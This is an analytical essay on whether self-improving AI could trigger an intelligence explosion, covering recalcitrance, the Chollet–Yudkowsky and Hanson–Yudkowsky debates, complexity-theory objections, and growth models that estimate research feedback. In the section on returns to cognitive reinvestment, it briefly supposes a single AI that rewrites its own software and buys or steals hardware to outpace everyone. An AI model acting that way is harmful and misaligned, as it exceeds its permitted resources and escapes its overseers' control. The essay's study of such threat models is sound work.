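| p | Growth in the long run | Time to 10× | Time to 1,000× | Time to 1,000,000× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
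| 0.1 | As t¹⁰ | 2.6 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | Linear | 9 | 999 | 999,999 |

When p is 0.1, recalcitrance rises without limit and there is no exponential growth. But if the unit of time is a month, the machine still becomes a thousand times as intelligent in ten months, instead of the seven that exponential growth would take. Even linear growth could be dangerous if it were quick enough. When p is 1, growth is linear, and if the unit is a day, the machine becomes a thousand times as intelligent in less than three years.

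Exponential growth can also be harmless. *Why AI may not foom*, another forum essay, cites rabbit populations and bank balances, which grow exponentially but slowly enough for people to control. Benthall infers from linear growth that there would be "much less catastrophic AI risk", but he would also need to know how fast that growth is.

These calculations assume that effort is proportional to intelligence, which might not be true either. If a machine that becomes twice as intelligent also gets twice as much hardware, it might put in four times the effort, and growth would be exponential again even with p equal to 1.

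The equation has a deeper problem, which the computer scientist Davis (2014) raised in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a single well-defined value, and Davis thinks important parts of the argument become much weaker without this assumption. Davis was criticising Bostrom, but Benthall uses the same equation. If I grows quadratically, then the square root of I grows linearly, and nobody has said which one measures intelligence. The value of p therefore means little until someone chooses a scale. Some later models avoid this difficulty by measuring the efficiency of AI software instead, although Ord warns that this makes them models of an explosion in efficiency, or in the supply of AI labour, and not really of intelligence.

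Benthall also makes a small mathematical mistake. In his linear case, where the rate of growth is (aI + b)/(cI + d), he says the rate approaches a/c from below whenever all four numbers are positive. But when bc is greater than ad, the rate approaches a/c from above. If a and c are 1, d is 9 and b is 20, a machine that starts at I = 1 grows at first by 2.1 per unit of time, and this rate falls towards 1. This could happen if a large team of researchers did most of the early work and then found that the same effort achieved less and less. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, since growth ends up linear either way.

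### What Bostrom wrote about recalcitrance

Bostrom expects diminishing returns from diet, drugs and brain emulations. Shortly after introducing the equation, he also says more generally that recalcitrance can rise because people often make the easiest improvements first and get diminishing returns once the "low-hanging fruits" have gone. Benthall uses almost the same phrase to explain what he thinks Bostrom missed.

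But Bostrom doesn't think difficulty has to keep rising. He compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges are easy, the next pieces are harder, and the last ones are easy again because so few places remain. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he expects genetic enhancement of human intelligence, by contrast, to get easier as the methods improve and then run into diminishing returns. He also expects the internet's contribution to collective intelligence to get harder to increase, now that people have invented search engines and email.

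Even so, Benthall has found a real weakness in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom discusses rising recalcitrance, but in the equations that produce his explosions, recalcitrance is constant or falling. His argument still depends on step 8 of Grace's summary, that recalcitrance will not grow much after the crossover. One LessWrong commenter who thought Benthall had overreached agreed with him here, writing that recalcitrance can't be a constant because it must depend on how capable the system already is.

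I think this is the part of Benthall's argument that survives. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to estimate how quickly improvements get harder to find, especially just above human level. Ruling one out requires the same estimate, which Benthall doesn't give. Bayes' rule can't provide it, because the rule describes a perfect reasoner, not how hard it is for an imperfect one to improve.

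## Do surroundings or the limits of computation hold back a self-improving AI?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion misunderstand intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that a mind is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. On this view, a machine that improved only its own code would be like a factory that tried to raise its output by speeding up only the conveyor belt. Chollet thinks most of such a machine's intelligence would have to come from outside, in addition to the data and hardware that Benthall thought it would eventually need.

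In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from AI Podcast Clips, he says that self-improvement is real, but that changing one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Some of his replies are decisive, and a few miss the point.

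### Brains, bodies and cultures

Chollet writes that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He cites the no free lunch theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The essay left the computer scientist Scott Aaronson "profoundly annoyed", partly because he considers the theorem trivial.

Yudkowsky explains why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't support Chollet's argument. Most possible problems have no pattern. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help you predict the next toss. But the real world has patterns, and some methods can learn more of them than others. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, or 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule can learn any bias in a coin, but it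 can't detect that a coin alternates between heads and tails, which a person would notice. People are more general predictors than Laplace's rule, and a machine could be more general than people.

Chollet's argument from genius is also weak. He says that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are nearly the same machine. Einstein's wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his career isn't evidence of what such a brain would do. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees could use Chollet's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no primate would ever build a rocket.

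Chollet's argument about upbringing is stronger. He says that children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return to civilisation, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learnt one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learnt to read. Yudkowsky agrees that minds need experience, but points out that this doesn't mean they need decades of it. His example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used none of the huge store of knowledge that human players had built up. It played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

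This shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. It shows much less about environments, because Go is a very unusual one. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result. But to find out whether a drug works, a machine has to wait and see what happens to the patients.

Mathematics is similar to Go in this respect, since a computer can check a formal proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. But the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was working on. AI research probably lies between Go and medicine. A machine can run the experiments on computers and measure the results,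 but big ones use a lot of chips and take a long time.

### How much does faster thinking help?

Chollet writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky finds this startling and asks what would happen if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their computers.

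Even this guess assumes a lot. Suppose research consists of thinking, which becomes a thousand times faster, and waiting for experiments, which doesn't change. Research would get 50 times faster only if researchers currently spend 98% of their time thinking. If they spend 90%, it gets about ten times faster, and if they spend half, only twice as fast. Yudkowsky expects them to adapt by running smaller experiments, which would help. Chollet is wrong to say that brains aren't a significant bottleneck, since even a twofold gain would be large. But his general point about bottlenecks still holds, and neither of them had measured how big the bottlenecks are.

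Chollet also claims that self-improving systems make linear progress in practice, and that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky cites world GDP as a counterexample. This refutes the general claim, but growth of a few per cent a year is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

Chollet's main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy, but doesn't defend this at length. His better explanation is that every new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas one AI could copy what another knows. Even so, Yudkowsky does less to answer this part of Chollet's essay than any other. If science has slowed because discoveries are getting harder to find, copying knowledge won't make them easier to find.

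### Can one project outgrow the world?

Chollet thinks that civilisation as a whole does the improving. Hanson had defended a similar view nine years earlier. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which they argued about it in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools good for making better tools. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

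The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

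He also listed conditions that affect how far a leader can get ahead. Leaders pull away when each win makes the next one easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They stay close to their rivals when information leaks, or when firms share standards and buy from one another.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer a bit quicker but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that thinks. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

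In the later MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gave another reason to doubt that large groups beat good thinkers. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. But one person can understand a whole chess position. Building an AI takes chips, data, software and much else, so Hanson's account of progress through thousands of small insights seems to fit it better.

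### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the dispute so that evidence could help settle it. He asked what the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much more thinking a system can do when it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k,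 the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So the length of each cycle matters as well as the return. An AI that had to build a chip factory for each improvement would be much slower than one that only had to edit its code, even if both got the same return.

In one of the three possibilities Yudkowsky describes, k is below 1 and the explosion fizzles, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy with uranium. Suppose that w units of work yield an improvement of only log(w), so that millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve little more than one. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work yield 6, and reinvesting those 6 raises the yield to about 6.000003.

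If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and each system contributes only a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the cycles are short, a single AI can rewrite its software, buy or steal more hardware, and outpace everyone else.

Hanson predicted very fast growth, with the world economy doubling in between a month and a year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

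Yudkowsky's argument for the third possibility relies on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Even a much better version would be evidence only about progress up to human brains, while step 8 of Grace's summary is about progress beyond human level.

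The events of late 2026 seem to favor Hanson's view on the narrower question of whether one project will outgrow the rest. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's models refuted a famous conjecture about hard problems on 16 October. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two companies released proofs of another famous conjecture within hours of each other on 23 November. Neither seems to have a long lead. Yudkowsky could reply that he was talking about an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and that nobody has built one yet.

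### Do hard problems prevent an explosion?

The fizzle scenario assumes that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing power for each further gain in performance. Some critics think computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger, supports this assumption.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but no runaway growth. One of his six arguments is that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. Suppose a problem involves n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to check all 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, and one a million times faster only about twenty more.

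Walsh writes about the problems an AI would have to solve. The writer Ramez Naam applied the same idea to designing the AI itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a long reply to such arguments, quotes his example. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it, he says, could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

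This figure contradicts his own example. A team of intelligence 1 that can design an AI of intelligence 2 can do 4 units of work. The AI can do twice as much in the same time, and those 8 units are enough to design a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The successor is 41% more intelligent than the AI that designed it.

Later generations level off at an intelligence of 4 only if each machine has to design the next one from scratch. If it can keep the existing design and do only the extra work, intelligence rises from 2 to 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and keeps rising by amounts that approach 2 per generation. This is Benthall's second growth model, with linear growth and no ceiling. The square is also only an assumption, since no theorem establishes how hard it is to design a mind of a given intelligence.

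### Worst cases and good approximations

Most of the famous results in complexity theory are about worst cases. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. One example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

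If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can find the shortest route on every map. But an algorithm might still find it on most maps people care about, or find a route that is nearly as short. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, people have solved the problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Finding the ideal settings for a neural network is also hard in the worst case, but developers train useful networks without finding them.

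Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of finding good shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but he adds that there are limits to how good the shortcuts can be. AI has since strengthened this part of his argument. The results OpenAI released in October 2026 include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

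Suppose, for example, that you want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. One fast algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more. But this limit also concerns the worst networks, and a program may get much closer to the maximum on an ordinary one.

The limits of computation also apply to human brains. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly. They would only need to be smarter than us and have better, though still imperfect, shortcuts.

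In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gives Walsh a similar answer about problems that no computer can solve. He argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need to solve them, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. His other suggestion, that machines could avoid most complexity limits by switching to something like quantum computing, is much less convincing. Aaronson warns in the heading of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution at once.

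### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, some NP-hard problems might take much less than exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. A better algorithm might shrink the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

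AI refuted this in October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows roughly as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Anthropic's model found its own algorithm with no human input. Computers have checked formal proofs of both results.

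But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant in the O, it is still about 0.9 for a billion variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm will never save time in practice.

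The new 3-SAT algorithm also does not improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT requires too many extra variables. P versus NP remains open, and the algorithm is far too slow to settle it.

Other AI results from the same months confirmed limits on computation. In November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long seen as an easier first step toward it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved a further limit the next day: the best exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices is exactly 9/4. Even with the best possible algorithms, doubling a large n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so an AI has proved a limit on one way of making AI more efficient. The schoolbook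 method is still far from that limit, since doubling n multiplies its work by 8.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that critics shouldn't treat such a conjecture as a known limit, because experts had relied on this one for 27 years before a machine found an algorithm they had missed. The refutation makes no real computation faster, so it won't help an AI improve itself. But the complexity objection was already weak, and it would remain weak even if someone proved that P ≠ NP. A self-improving AI would need good solutions to the particular problems that arise in AI research, and worst-case theorems don't establish how hard those are.

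## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Improvements to AI probably get harder to find, but that isn't enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems do the research, better software also provides more researchers to look for the next improvement. Economists have worked out how quickly the difficulty must rise to cancel this advantage. Nobody knows whether it rises that quickly, because some estimates are above that rate, others are below it, and they depend heavily on guesses.

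### Thorstad's grounds for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than they can justify. They claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that such explosive growth would follow.

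He starts from the view that such a claim is extraordinary and needs unusually strong evidence. Fast growth often stops. For example, a 1960 model predicted that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. It is like fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish that are easiest to catch go first, so each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

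Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as it had at the start. He doesn't think AIs doing the research would escape the problem, because the remaining improvements are harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

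He also argues that a single step AI can't speed up is enough to hold back the whole process, just as waiting for experiments would hold back Yudkowsky's faster researchers. He also points to physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. He invites defenders of the intelligence-explosion argument to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

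This last ground is weak because the answer depends on the scale. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in points and exponentially in odds. Ord also mentions a measure that has grown exponentially in recent years, the "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. He warns that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability at certain computer tasks, so the time horizon may not be the measure of intelligence that Thorstad asked for.

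### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then examines two defences of the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that whenever designers become more intelligent, they get better at building intelligent machines by at least the same proportion. If that's true, a machine 10% better than its designer can build a successor at least 10% better again, and the improvements never shrink. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He thought the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important.

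Thorstad has two good replies. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet found the easiest improvements, so his success is little evidence about the thousandth round of improvement. Second, Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design computers.

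Thorstad thinks Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are mostly either modest or circular. A machine could read the whole Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. The idea that a single missing insight might produce superintelligence just restates the hope that an explosion is possible.

Thorstad's most specific criticism is of Bostrom's dramatic case, in which capability doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Bostrom compared this to Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, has been rising.

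Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow for transistors. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip, and the number added each year, by about three million. Effort rose 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, which is less than Bostrom's assumption implies. But the effort per doubling rose, so Thorstad's conclusion does hold if intelligence grows with the logarithm of the transistor count, since every doubling then adds the same amount of intelligence.

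Several readers objected to the paper when Riley Harris summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One wrote that standard models of economic growth predict explosive growth if AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can buy more AI workers, even though they assume that ideas get harder to find. Someone defending the paper replied that it presents diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and asks whether anyone has given an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

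That's a fair defence of Thorstad's logic. But the objector is right that growth can be explosive even as ideas get harder to find, and the growth models show why.

### The research race as an equation

Most of these models start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much compute to reach a given capability. Let N be the number of researchers. Then

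dA/dt = δ · N^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas run out. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same researchers take twice as long to improve it by another 10%.

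With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth in A slows down. Now suppose AI can do all of the research, and the compute available for running it stays fixed at C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so N = C·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A now speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ by adding researchers, and slows it down by a factor of 2^β by making further improvements harder to find. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

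Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer. The next table shows the total time in each case, with the first doubling taking one unit of time.

| Improvement in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Million-fold (20 doublings) | 11 | 20 | 42 |
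| Trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 14 | 40 | 209 |
| Infinite | 15 | Never | Never |

The value of r makes a huge difference in the long run but a much smaller one at the start. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, a thousandfold increase takes either seven and a half months or fourteen, depending on r, and most people would find both alarming.

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so it can be estimated from history. If efficiency and cumulative effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

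In Thorstad's figures for Moore's law, research increased 18-fold over 43 years, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5. This is his best-documented example of ideas getting harder to find, yet progress would accelerate sharply if the chips could do the research themselves. They would also need new factories, which this equation leaves out. *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) makes the same general point that each improvement can need more work than the last while progress still gets faster in calendar time.

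A more serious problem is that the equation treats making AI better as equivalent to having more of it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That's hard to believe. Running more copies of a system doesn't help with tasks it can't do, so the paper's own model separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

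### How big is r?

Forethought has made the most detailed attempt to put numbers into this kind of model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a median estimate of 1.2 for r. They started with data on computer vision, where software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and then made a series of adjustments.

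| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are larger than the gap between the final estimate of r and 1. In the second row, for example, Davidson and Houlden double r because a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. They had estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and chose 2. Without this adjustment, the later steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

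They also estimate r from gains in running efficiency alone, which avoids having to value extra capability. The result is between 1 and 2, so they think r is fairly likely to be above 1 even on this narrower measure. But they don't apply the last three adjustments in the table, which would lower the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden are so uncertain about r that they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they treat each doubling within it as equally likely. This implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1. If both ends of the range were halved, the chance would be 27%.

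### How big would the explosion be?

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the company's compute stays fixed. Besides r, the result depends mainly on how much faster software progress becomes at full automation and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess that progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and that efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten.

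They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and compute. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase.

The chance of getting three years of progress in one year doesn't depend on r alone. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so if software improves eight times as fast, overall progress is four times as fast as it has been recently, even with no growth in compute. Progress could then slow somewhat and still cover three years in one. Acceleration matters more for the bigger outcomes. In their model, at the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time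 than the last, because research also needs experiments, and the compute for them is fixed.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their inputs are mostly guesses. One source for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. Estimates of the limits of software involve judgements about how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. They warn that the uncertainty in every input carries through to the results. They also worry that weaker AI systems will find many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

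In the version that models this gradual build-up, the chance of getting ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But this version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, because software is less advanced when the simulation begins. The simulation shows which assumptions lead to a large explosion, but its percentages are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Is progress already sustaining itself?

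Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for a way to test the feedback loop as it happens. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper asks whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. This happens if

r × (growth in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

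They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. When efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, capability rises by about 6.5 points. They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive.

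Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure at about 9% per point. They base this on a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as fast with AI, and they spread that speed-up over the 16 points that models had gained since early 2025. The speed-up would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the effect of each extra point to keep growing.

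The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast AI algorithms improve. The paper lists several estimates of that rate, and the highest is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that were right and research inputs were still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the paper's 9%. We therefore can't tell from the available data whether the loop already sustains itself. In a note about the paper, researchers at METR call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

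An acceleration could also be real but brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of AI research than with others, and some of those parts have limited room for improvement. For example, chip code that runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

They also describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This looks much like Thorstad's pond, at least for these agents on this task.

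### When growth pays for more chips

All these calculations hold compute fixed, but a company with better AI can earn more money and buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add this to the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. In their version, research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

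The loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose acceleration requires a strength of 1 and the software loop has a strength of 0.8. If spending on chips and data adds another 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields. Their formula reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

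Benthall suggests that hardware and data from outside might become harder to get, but in the NBER model the machine's own output pays for them. A feedback loop that runs through the economy is still slower than one that runs through software, because people have to build data centres and chip factories. Those facilities would also give governments something visible to regulate.

### Can ideas replace experiments?

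The more that better thinking can replace experiments, the less a fixed supply of chips would slow down AI researchers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose labour and compute are equally important at first, and AI then increases labour 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, while compute stays the same.

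| σ | Increase in total research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2.58 | About 300-fold |

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They also showed that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, software can improve explosively only if ideas get easier to find as it improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have caused an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

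Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, they must be able to use compute in place of employees. Whitfill and Wu found that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.58% more compute per employee. This puts σ at 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible.

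Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming instead that researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, so the same chips can run fewer useful experiments as models grow. After they adjusted for the size of companies' training runs, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

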